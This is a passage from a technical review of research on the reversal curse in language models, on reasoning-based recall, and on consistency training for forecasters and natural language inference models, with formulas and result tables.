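After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. After masked language modeling, it mostly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that neither model has a simple, reusable operation for reversing a fact, and that each more likely stores the reverse as an additional entry. It is less clear which objective groups facts more strongly by entity, because the distances point to masked fine-tuning and the probe points to masked language modeling.

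### What these tests can miss

The distance test would find some separation however the model stored its facts, because one state must lead to "fep" and the other to "dax". In natural sentences, the two directions also differ in topic. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is about Daphne, while the reversed sentence is about the film. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore expected the states to be closer than those of unrelated facts, but not to coincide. Their models are also small by current standards, and 20 facts is a small sample.

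*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* seems at first to contradict the idea of two entries, since it argues that forward training and reverse queries draw on shared storage. It analyzes a network with one layer. When B is at position $j$ and the blank is at position $i$, B adds

$$\alpha_{i,j} \, Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for answering A. Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the blank pays to B, which depends on their positions, and $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B supports the answer A, which does not. Training on "(blank) is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the query "B is (blank)" uses the same number.

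In the accompanying experiments, training included no reversed sequences. The one-layer masked model still answered 34% to 56% of reversed queries correctly, depending on sequence length, while a next-token model scored 0%. As the theory predicts, accuracy also depended on how position was encoded. On ten-token sequences, mixing position into the stored content cut reverse accuracy from 43.1% to 11.5%, while keeping position almost entirely separate raised it to 99.8%.

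This explains how practice with a blank at the start of a sentence helps with a blank at the end. But in both cases the network is getting A from B. Getting B from A uses a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, which training on "(blank) is B" leaves unchanged. So this network also has two entries for each fact, and the theory fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' interpretation better than it first appears to.

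A more serious gap is that a linear probe can detect only linear structure, as the researchers acknowledge. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, found a structure of the kind that such a probe could miss. They represented a relation $r$ by a grid of numbers $M_r$ that scores how well a subject $s$ and an object $o$ fit together:

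$$s^\top M_r \, o = o^\top M_r^\top s.$$

Flipping the grid for "husband" along its diagonal gives a grid for "wife", so a single grid can serve both directions for every couple.

Kim and colleagues trained 27 next-token models on facts about 1,000 invented families, leaving out who was whose father or mother in half of the families. Every model learned its training facts perfectly, but the models failed on the missing facts unless training included strong weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero and so discourages memorizing each fact separately. With strong weight decay, some models inferred nearly all the missing parents, while others that differed only in their random starting point still failed. In a successful model, a probe for the grid structure was over 95% accurate in the middle layers, while probes for simpler linear rules stayed near the one-in-three accuracy of guessing.

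Next-token training usually fails to teach reversal, but these models learned to reverse facts about some families after seeing others in full. The task was easier than reversing an isolated fact, because relatives shared a family name, which narrowed the choice to about three people. Even so, the result shows that a model can have a general rule for reversal that linear probes do not find, and masked models might have one too.

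### Changing one direction after training

Editing a fact gives a more direct test of how a model stores it. If both directions depend on the same stored information, changing one should change the other. Kim and colleagues compared a model that had inferred the missing parents with one that had not. They gave 50 women new husbands by training each model further on the new "husband" fact alone. Both models learned the new husbands almost perfectly. In the model that had inferred the parents, the change usually carried over to related facts, such as who the new husband's wife was and who the children's father was, but in the other model it almost never did.

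Before the edits, both models answered all the original versions of these questions correctly, because the training data had included all the facts about the edited families. Both models would therefore have passed a consistency check on those families. In the model that failed, the answers agreed only because training had covered each of them, so changing one left the others out of date. Even a complete check of the existing facts would miss this kind of patching.

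Coda-Forno and colleagues did not edit their masked models, so it is unknown whether the two directions would still agree after an edit. As a next step, they suggest objectives that tie the two directions together, including consistency constraints. A loss that compares only the model's outputs might not be enough, because two separately stored entries that agree would satisfy it.

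## Reasoning before answering: a repair that reaches facts it was not trained on

The repairs described so far changed what a model stores, and they mostly helped only with the facts that the extra training covered. A model can also work out a new fact from stored ones by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2026, researchers trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. The model then did better on a second body of facts that it had never practiced reasoning about, but it was still poor at reversing isolated facts.

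Earlier, *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reported that models trained on synthetic facts failed completely at finding a name from the details linked to it, even when they reasoned in writing first. It recommended adding reversed text to the training documents instead.

### Three stages of training

The Gemini team used a simplified version of the invented world that Lampinen and colleagues had built, in which nonsense words replace real categories and properties. Each category inherits the properties of the category above it. If dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, then dogs are warm-blooded. The test asks for conclusions of this kind, and for reversals, that the training text never states. Training had three stages:

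- *Learning the facts.* The team fine-tuned the model on 7,140 documents, a mixture of encyclopedia-style articles and questions with answers.
- *Examples of useful reasoning.* For 10 questions, the model also saw a written-out train of thought that led to the answer.
- *Reinforcement learning.* The model wrote its own reasoning and answers to 974 questions, and training made the reasoning that ended in correct answers more likely.

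In the second stage, the team's prompt for generating the examples set out a procedure that works around one-way recall, so the model did not have to discover one itself. Under this procedure, reasoning about France can include facts whose subject is France, such as its most famous landmark, but it cannot include a sentence whose subject is the Eiffel Tower until it has turned to the Eiffel Tower. The reasoning first follows links from one subject to the next. If that fails, it lists possible answers and checks what can be recalled about each. The examples also include deliberate mistakes followed by corrections.

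The team compared this model with two others. One was trained only on the documents. The other was also trained on augmented data, which is extra text that a language model derives from the documents. The language model that Lampinen and colleagues had used for this wrote rephrased and reversed sentences, as well as inferences that linked one document to the rest of the training set. Both comparison models also went through reinforcement learning but answered without reasoning, so reinforcement learning alone cannot explain the reasoning model's advantage.

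### A second body of facts

The decisive comparison used a second invented world with new names. The models read another 7,140 documents about this world in the first stage. Later training included no augmentation for it and no reinforcement learning questions about it.

On this second body of facts, augmentation gave no measurable gain over plain fine-tuning. The reasoning model kept most of its advantage, especially on questions that required several steps. When the team sampled several answers per question and kept the best, the reasoning model often matched a model that had the documents in its prompt.

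One possible flaw is that a model reasoning about the first world might mention facts about the second, and a reward for the final answer would then reinforce those facts too. To prevent this leakage, the team began every question with a phrase that identified its world, and the model learned to keep to that world's entities.

The second world resembled the first, with the same number of levels and the same branching, though five of its seven basic categories had a different kind of property, such as an ability instead of an attribute. The result therefore shows transfer to new facts under familiar rules, but doesn't show that the model could reason about knowledge arranged differently.

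Augmentation could still be useful, since a developer who has the second set of documents could augment those too, without labels. But the developer would have to do this for every new body of facts and anticipate which conclusions people will ask for.

### Reversing one fact by guessing and checking

Reasoning helps most when the model can reach the answer through a chain of facts, each recalled in the direction it was learned. Reversing a single isolated fact offers no such chain. If the model has only learned that a certain person is a free-diver, nothing it can recall about free-divers leads back to the name.

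The team tested this case on the fictional celebrities from the original reversal experiments. The model learned 120 names, 60 of them only in sentences that put the name before the description. Reinforcement learning used 30 of those 60, and the test used the other 30. The training data also included 120 requests for a random name from the set, with no description. Without these requests, the model might never have produced those 60 names, because it had only seen them at the start of a sentence in training.

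One successful answer shows how the model reversed a fact. The model had to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It proposed Cassidy Hammond, recalled that Hammond was an architect, and moved on to other names, including Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer. After more than 20 wrong names, it reached Dominic Mullins and recalled a description that matched the question. It then tried several more people, including another free-diver who had reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, before settling on Mullins.

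This search carries out the Bayes calculation in words. Every check goes from name to description, the direction the model was trained in, so the model never retrieves the name from the description.

The method fails if the right name never comes up, or if the model misremembers a description and accepts the wrong person. A simple calculation shows how quickly small errors add up. Suppose a model goes through $N$ names in random order and stops at the first one it accepts. It always accepts the right name, but it also accepts each wrong name with probability $f$. If the right name is in position $i$, the model reaches it only after rejecting the $i-1$ names before it. Averaged over all positions, the chance of a correct answer is

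$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-f)^{i-1} = \frac{1-(1-f)^N}{Nf}.$$

With 120 names, the answer is right 58% of the time at a 1% error rate and 17% of the time at a 5% error rate. With 1,000 names, it is right 10% of the time at a 1% error rate.

In practice, a model's checks are error-prone. In the successful answer above, the model credited two people with the same mystery series and two with finding the same lost city. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that invented facts in a model's reasoning make a false final answer more likely. They could raise accuracy by favoring reasoning whose factual statements were all true.

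On the celebrity test, the reasoning model clearly beat plain fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts per question. But the reasoning model was seldom right on a single attempt. It scored higher when one correct answer among several attempts was enough. That measure is generous, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to believe. The model still scored well below one that had the facts in its prompt.

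The team suspects the remaining difficulty comes from the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and next-word training, which stores facts as rigid links from a key to a value. However, Ma and colleagues proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts without reasoning when their identity statements are added to its training data.

### Stored answers and learned procedures

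A reversed sentence in the training data gives the model one more answer to store. Masked training seems to do something similar, since *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found signs of separate entries for the two directions. An extra entry about eagles does not help the model answer a question about dax and fep. By contrast, a procedure such as "list the candidates and check each one" applies to any facts the model can recall forwards, including facts that were not used to teach it the procedure.

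After training, a stored answer is available at once, but it can go out of date when somebody edits the fact it came from, as happened in one of Kim and colleagues' models. A derived answer should follow the edit, because the model works it out afresh each time. However, this takes extra computation for every question, and the answers the model gives without reasoning may still contradict each other.

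Other experiments support the idea that reinforcement learning can teach a way of finding facts. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions about rare facts, which the models could not answer and had probably never read. They then tested the models on common facts that the models had probably read many times but had also failed to produce. The two sets shared no kinds of relation, so learning the answers to one could not supply answers to the other. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

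| Training on the rare facts | Accuracy on the common facts |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Correct answers supplied from outside | 0.96% |
| The model's own correct attempts, collected once | 2.40% |
| The model's own correct attempts, collected afresh throughout training | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning with fresh attempts throughout | 10.1% |

The starting score is zero because the researchers chose questions that the model had failed three times, so a few later successes could be luck. But luck would have helped every method equally, and supplying the answers gained less than one point. Most of the gain came from training on fresh attempts. Learning from the attempts that currently succeed seems to teach the model something that it doesn't get from answers alone. The model still failed to recover about 90% of the common facts.

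The model may not learn anything that looks like a procedure. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions that people had typed into Google, which the training had not used. Yet its reasoning was only slightly longer and not clearly better. When training corrected an answer, the model often just named the right answer sooner. Some of the transfer in such experiments may therefore come from better guessing, which is harder to inspect than the search for the free-diver.

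All three experiments used labels, so none of them is consistency training. The reward in each depended on whether the final answer was correct, and in the Gemini experiment the second-stage examples also came from known answers. The result is still useful for label-free supervision, because the model learned to reason on questions with labels and kept doing so on similar facts in the second invented world, which needed no labels of its own.

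### Reasoning models on real facts

Reverse questions are still slightly harder for current reasoning models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the original passage, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. For example, if a passage mentions the band Oasis and then the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig, the reverse question gives the club and asks for the band.

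To separate facts that a model lacks from facts it has stored but cannot recall, the researchers first checked whether it could supply the missing detail when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 did so for 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about the facts it had stored, but only 74% of reverse questions. Reasoning added about 12 percentage points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

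This is much better than Gemini's result on the fictional celebrities, probably in large part because the facts are different. Other web pages may state a Wikipedia fact in the opposite order, so the model may have learned it in both directions. Questions about real facts also contain clues to the answer. A model asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk might recall that the club was in Manchester, think of Manchester bands, and check each one. A fictional celebrity's description gives no hint of the name, because the two were paired at random.

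Whether a model was trained to reason also matters. Reasoning narrowed the gap in GPT-5 and other models with this training, but a prompt to reason step by step did not narrow it in Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, which had no such training.

Calderon and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a failure of recall and think the models know the link in both directions. Their evidence is that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from four answers. But models can pass a multiple-choice test with forward knowledge alone, as they did with the fictional celebrities. Reasoning may close the gap in the same way, with the model supplying the options itself.

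The result of a consistency check depends on whether the model can reason first. Between 10% and 20% of the facts were accessible to the leading models only with reasoning. A check that allows reasoning will miss contradictions that reappear when the same model has to answer immediately.

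## A forecaster corrected on one rule and tested on others

The reasoning models learned from questions with known answers, but forecasts have none until the events happen, so forecasting is a natural place to use consistency instead. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) adjusted a language model's forecasts to fit one rule of probability better, then tested them on that rule and others. The forecasts improved on the chosen rule, but they did not reliably improve on the others or become more accurate.

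### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

To compare violations of different rules, a tester needs a common unit. Paleka and colleagues use arbitrage, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, a trader can bet against both and profit whichever party wins.

The measure treats each forecast as a price that a trader can change. Moving the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ earns the trader $\log p' - \log p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p') - \log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The inconsistency of a group of related forecasts is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee, which is zero when the forecasts obey the rule.

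Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability $a$ and its opposite probability $b$. The trader moves the prices to $q$ and $1-q$, choosing $q$ so that the profit is the same whether or not the event happens. That guaranteed profit is

$$V(a,b) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives

$$V(0.5, 0.6) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{0.20} + \sqrt{0.30}\right) \approx -2\log(0.995) \approx 0.01,$$

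and the trader's prices are about 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of only 0.0001, so small random differences hardly matter. Mistakes near certainty cost more. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of about 0.057.

### Consistent forecasters tend to be accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules on two sets of questions whose outcomes were already known. One set came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. All the events happened after the forecasting models' training data ended. The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, some of which reasoned before answering. Each forecaster answered the related questions separately.

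The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The table shows the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Rule | What it requires | Site questions | News questions |
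|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" fits within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" fits within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
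| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q", weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on the conditional rules tracked accuracy well on both sets, but for negation, the simplest rule, the correlation with accuracy was positive on one set and negative on the other. With at most 15 forecasters in the comparison, any single correlation is imprecise. Paleka and colleagues also point out that stronger models are likely to be better at both consistency and forecasting. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all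 ten rules together.

The overall pattern also appears in newer models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They ranked the models by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against those probabilities, and by Brier score, which measures accuracy. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have affected their Brier scores.

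### Correcting a forecast after the model gives it

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate too. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster to find out. It answers a question in three steps:

1. A language model writes related questions that fall under a chosen rule. For negation, it writes the opposite of the original question.
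2. The underlying forecaster answers the original question and the related ones separately.
3. The system calculates the consistent set of forecasts that would earn the trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the one for the original question.

For a paraphrase, the third step amounts to averaging the two forecasts' log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 both become about 0.55.

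Even so, the corrected forecaster can break the rule it was corrected on. Suppose the underlying forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. When someone asks the original question, the system combines 0.5 with 0.6 and returns about 0.55. When someone asks the first paraphrase, the system writes a new paraphrase of it, combines 0.6 with 0.7 and returns about 0.65. The two answers are still 0.1 apart because the system corrected each one against a different paraphrase.

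Repeating the procedure on the already corrected forecasts can help, and each round brings in more paraphrases. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the forecasts settle on values strictly between 0 and 1, the inconsistency on the rule used for the correction shrinks to zero. They expected negation to work especially well, because negating a question twice nearly gives back the original.

Correcting the forecast for one question on all ten rules takes 49 calls to a language model, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, Paleka and colleagues estimated that one round would cost about $0.02 per question and four rounds about $2,500. They therefore tested only a few versions, each using one or two rules.

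### Better on one rule, worse on others

The next table shows the average guaranteed profit for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions, before correction and after four rounds. Lower numbers are better. For expected evidence, each round used a new related question instead of correcting the already corrected forecasts.

| Tested on | No correction | Corrected on negation | Corrected on paraphrase | Corrected on both | Corrected on expected evidence |
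|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| And-or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
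| Chained conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version of the forecaster improved on the rules used to correct it. Correcting on negation cut negation violations by almost 90%, but it made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent with five other rules. This is worse than fixing only the cases that were checked, which would have left the other rules as they were.

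The damage is possible because one forecast can fall under several rules. In an invented example, a forecaster gives P a probability of 0.3, Q 0.4, and "P and Q" 0.2, which satisfies the "and" rule. But it gives the opposite of "P and Q" only 0.5, when the negation rule requires 0.8. Correcting on negation raises "P and Q" from 0.2 to about 0.33. If the forecasts for P and not-P already add up to 1, P stays at 0.3, so the forecaster now rates P and Q together as likelier than P alone.

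Correcting on expected evidence instead improved consistency on all ten rules, as well as the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues do not treat this as clear evidence that the rule improves forecasts in general. Each round adds the forecaster's answers to new related questions, so some of the gain may come from using more forecasts. They suggest comparing this version with a model that simply considers the same related questions before it answers.

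### The forecaster that always answers 50%

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across existing models doesn't show what will happen when somebody optimizes for consistency, because greater ability may improve both. A correction or a training penalty acts on consistency directly, and a model can be consistent without any ability.

The simplest strategy is to answer 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues note that this passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, and it passes seven of the ten overall. It fails the "but" rule, which would require 0.5 to equal 0.5 + 0.5, and the two conditional rules, the simpler of which would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5. Its Brier score is always 0.25, and Paleka and colleagues excluded any forecaster that did worse than that from their correlations.

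The three rules it fails are the three that best tracked accuracy on the news questions. A developer who optimized only for the other seven could get a forecaster that scores perfectly on them but is useless.

Paleka and colleagues suggest two ways to make it harder for a forecaster to pass the checks without being coherent. One is to sample several rules at random for each question, on the theory that a forecaster can't easily satisfy many different rules without a consistent picture of the world. The other is to use a second AI system as an adversary to generate checks that the forecaster is likely to fail.

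A third approach replaces the list of rules altogether. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a penalty that covers everything the laws of probability imply about a given set of forecasts. For forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of events $E_1, \dots, E_n$, it is

$$L(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_{\omega} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\left(\mathbf{1}[E_i \text{ happens in } \omega] - p_i\right),$$

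where $b_i$ is the size of the bet on event $i$, negative for a bet against it, and $\omega$ runs over all the possible outcomes. This is again the largest profit that a trader can guarantee, but here the prices stay fixed and the total stake is limited to 1. In one case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave two neighboring ranges of stock returns probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, and gave the two ranges combined 0.8167. Staking a third on each range and a third against the combination guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

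If $L(p)$ is zero, no further test of the same forecasts can find a contradiction, but tests with new questions can. Andrews and Sarkar found more inconsistency when the same number of questions had closer logical links between two stocks or two days. They also point out that a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% would score zero.

### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

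ArbitrageForecaster is a wrapper that adjusts a model's answers after the model gives them, without changing its parameters. The experiment therefore can't show whether consistency training would teach a model something that carries over to other rules. More recent work has trained models for this purpose.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to correct forecasts from GPT-5.1. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote three kinds of related questions: the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 searched the web and gave a forecast with its reasoning for each question. The Qwen model then read the whole group and produced new forecasts.

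Its training loss weighted three terms about equally: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, a consistency loss for the three rules, and a penalty for differing from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The table shows the changes relative to GPT-5.1 on 1,587 later questions, along with results for some of the other approaches Yuan and colleagues tried. "Totals" covers opposites and sets of alternatives, whose probabilities must add up to 1.

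| Method | Brier score | Violations on totals | Violations on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Training without the consistency loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Training without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest fully consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

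The consistency loss made the forecasts much more consistent, but accuracy improved about as much without it. Access to GPT-5.1's reasoning mattered more for accuracy, as it could help the Qwen model judge which of two conflicting forecasts to trust. The last two methods removed every violation, but neither helped accuracy as much as full training, and one reduced it.

Training on outcomes alone also removed many violations. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions drawn from news, rewarding only accurate answers and well-judged probabilities. The model's long-term predictions also became more consistent on the checks from Paleka and colleagues.

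Yuan and colleagues tested the model on new questions but used the same three rules as in training, so their result shows transfer only to new facts. The prompt also included the related forecasts, so the model didn't need to keep separate answers consistent from memory.

### Training against an opponent that bets

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to give consistent probabilities when it answers each question separately, and also tested it on rules left out of training. The training loss included the profit a trader could guarantee from inconsistencies between the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation, and between its probabilities for the same statement in a Russian and an English question format.

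In the first experiment, the model also trained on the right answers to factual questions, but nothing rewarded accurate probabilities for the statements in the bets. On held-out statements, the typical profit from negation fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the factual questions alone. However, in two of the four runs the model became consistent by sacrificing accuracy, and it did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of inferences. Dragonevskiy found that this collapse took two forms. In one, the model gave every statement a probability of 0.5, which shows that the always-50% forecaster can arise in training. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

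A second experiment added a Brier penalty on the betting statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs now met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Accuracy on held-out facts averaged 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the betting penalty. Without the betting penalty, the Brier penalty did not reduce the disagreement between question formats, so it could not have produced all of the gain in consistency.

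This training also helped with transitivity, a rule that the bets had not covered. Transitivity requires that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The average profit from violations of this rule fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015 after this training, but rose to 0.020 after ordinary training on facts. It was lower than after ordinary training in all ten runs. Much of the benefit over ordinary training therefore came from avoiding that rise.

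This is some of the best evidence here that training does more than fix the cases that were checked, but the gain is small and limited. The transitivity questions used the same relations as the bets, such as "higher than". Dragonevskiy also notes that a model can easily satisfy the transitivity rule by being extremely confident, whether or not it is right. On a second untrained rule, about two statements being true together, the first experiment left the model almost unchanged, at 0.069 compared with 0.070.

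Dragonevskiy also tried a limited version of the adversary that Paleka and colleagues had suggested. A small network divided its stake among eight possible bets. Four of them rested on false logical relations and could never guarantee a profit, but the network had no labels identifying them. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the other four, up from about 50%, and the model trained against it became about as consistent as one trained against the calculated best bets. But the network only chose among prewritten bets, so the experiment doesn't show whether an adversary could discover new kinds of inconsistency.

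## Logical rules that carry over to unseen inputs: sentence pairs, facts and rule-judging models

Training a model to follow a logical rule can make it follow that rule on inputs it has never seen. The clearest cases involve sentence pairs, everyday facts, and judge models, which decide whether another model's response breaks a set of rules. For sentence pairs and judge models, the prompt contains everything the model has to compare, but to reverse a stored fact, a model has to recall the answer.

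### Turning a rule about contradiction into a loss

In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Contradiction works in both directions, so if "John is on a train to Berlin" contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", the second sentence also contradicts the first. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, found that BERT broke this rule for about 60% of the pairs it labelled a contradiction in at least one order.

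A rule is either satisfied or broken, but training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues used the product t-norm, a way of doing logic with numbers between 0 and 1. If the model assigns probability $a$ to A and $b$ to B, "A and B" has the value $ab$, and "if A then B" has the value $\min(1, b/a)$.

Let $c_{PH}$ be the probability the model gives to "P contradicts H", and $c_{HP}$ the probability it gives to "H contradicts P". Each statement should imply the other, so the rule becomes

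$$\min\left(1, \frac{c_{HP}}{c_{PH}}\right) \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c_{PH}}{c_{HP}}\right).$$

At least one of these factors is always 1, and the other is the smaller probability divided by the larger. Taking the negative logarithm gives the symmetry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = \left|\log c_{PH} - \log c_{HP}\right|.$$

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the product is 0.25 and the loss is about 1.39. The loss is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and computing it doesn't require knowing whether the sentences contradict each other. On a labeled example, the same method gives the ordinary training loss, $-\log$ of the probability of the right label, so the two losses combine naturally.

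Li and colleagues also wrote a loss for transitivity, which concerns three sentences. If P entails H and H contradicts Z, for example, then P must contradict Z. With $e_{PH}$ as the probability that P entails H, the penalty for breaking this rule is

$$\max\left(0,\ \log e_{PH} + \log c_{HZ} - \log c_{PZ}\right).$$

The full transitivity loss adds up four penalties of this kind, one for each combination of labels that restricts the third.

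### Results on new sentence pairs

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on two standard collections of labeled sentence pairs, then fine-tuned it again with the consistency losses added. They first applied the symmetry loss to the labeled pairs and to the same pairs with the two sentences swapped, then also to 100,000 unlabeled pairs of image captions. Finally, they added the transitivity loss on 100,000 unlabeled groups of three captions. They tested on another 100,000 groups.

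The table shows two violation rates for each rule. The first is the share of all test cases that violate the rule. The second is the share of violations among only the cases where the rule applied, such as pairs that the model called a contradiction in at least one order.

| Added to ordinary training | Symmetry, all cases | Symmetry, where it applied | Transitivity, all cases | Transitivity, where it applied |
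|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.3% | 59.7% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| Symmetry loss on labeled pairs | 6.2% | 28.1% | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Symmetry loss on captions too | 1.4% | 26.8% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Symmetry and transitivity losses | 1.1% | 25.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

Every test pair was new, so the symmetry results show transfer to new facts under the same rule. The symmetry loss also transferred to a different rule, reducing transitivity violations before the researchers added any transitivity loss. Accuracy on the two standard tests barely changed, going from 90.3% to 90.2% on one and from 84.0% to 84.2% on the other.

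The consistency losses reduced symmetry violations more than extra labels did. A model trained with both losses on 1% of the labels broke the symmetry rule in 7.8% of cases, compared with 19.3% for the model trained on all the labels without the losses.

However, some of the improvement came from the model calling fewer pairs contradictions. In one run, the number of test pairs that it called a contradiction in at least one order fell from 26,803 to 5,327, and the share of those pairs with mismatched labels fell from 60% to 24%. The first change cut violations by a factor of about five and the second by a factor of about two and a half, so more of the reduction came from the rule applying to fewer pairs.

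The model was labeling many more pairs neutral instead. Those labels may often have been right, because the captions were random sentences on the same topic, but nobody could check without correct labels to compare them with. When Li and colleagues trained with no labels, the losses could push every prediction to neutral, which is consistent but useless.

The transitivity gains were also uneven. When the model labeled P as entailing H and H as entailing Z, it failed to label P as entailing Z 16.0% of the time before consistency training and 15.1% afterwards. When it labeled P as entailing H and H as contradicting Z, the failure rate went from 49.6% to 46.5%. Most of the improvement was on the two rules that start from a neutral pair. So although the overall violation rate fell sharply, the model learned little about chaining entailments.

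Li and colleagues warn that training on one kind of consistency may not always help with another. When they trained with the symmetry loss on labeled pairs alone, transitivity violations rose from 2.1% to 3.0% as the training data grew from 1% of the labeled pairs to all of them. They suspect that vocabulary differences between the labeled pairs and the captions contributed to the increase.

### Rules about stored facts

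A model can also learn to apply logical rules to facts it has to recall. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked a model separate questions such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and "Is a daffodil mortal?" If it answers yes to the first, it should answer yes to the second.
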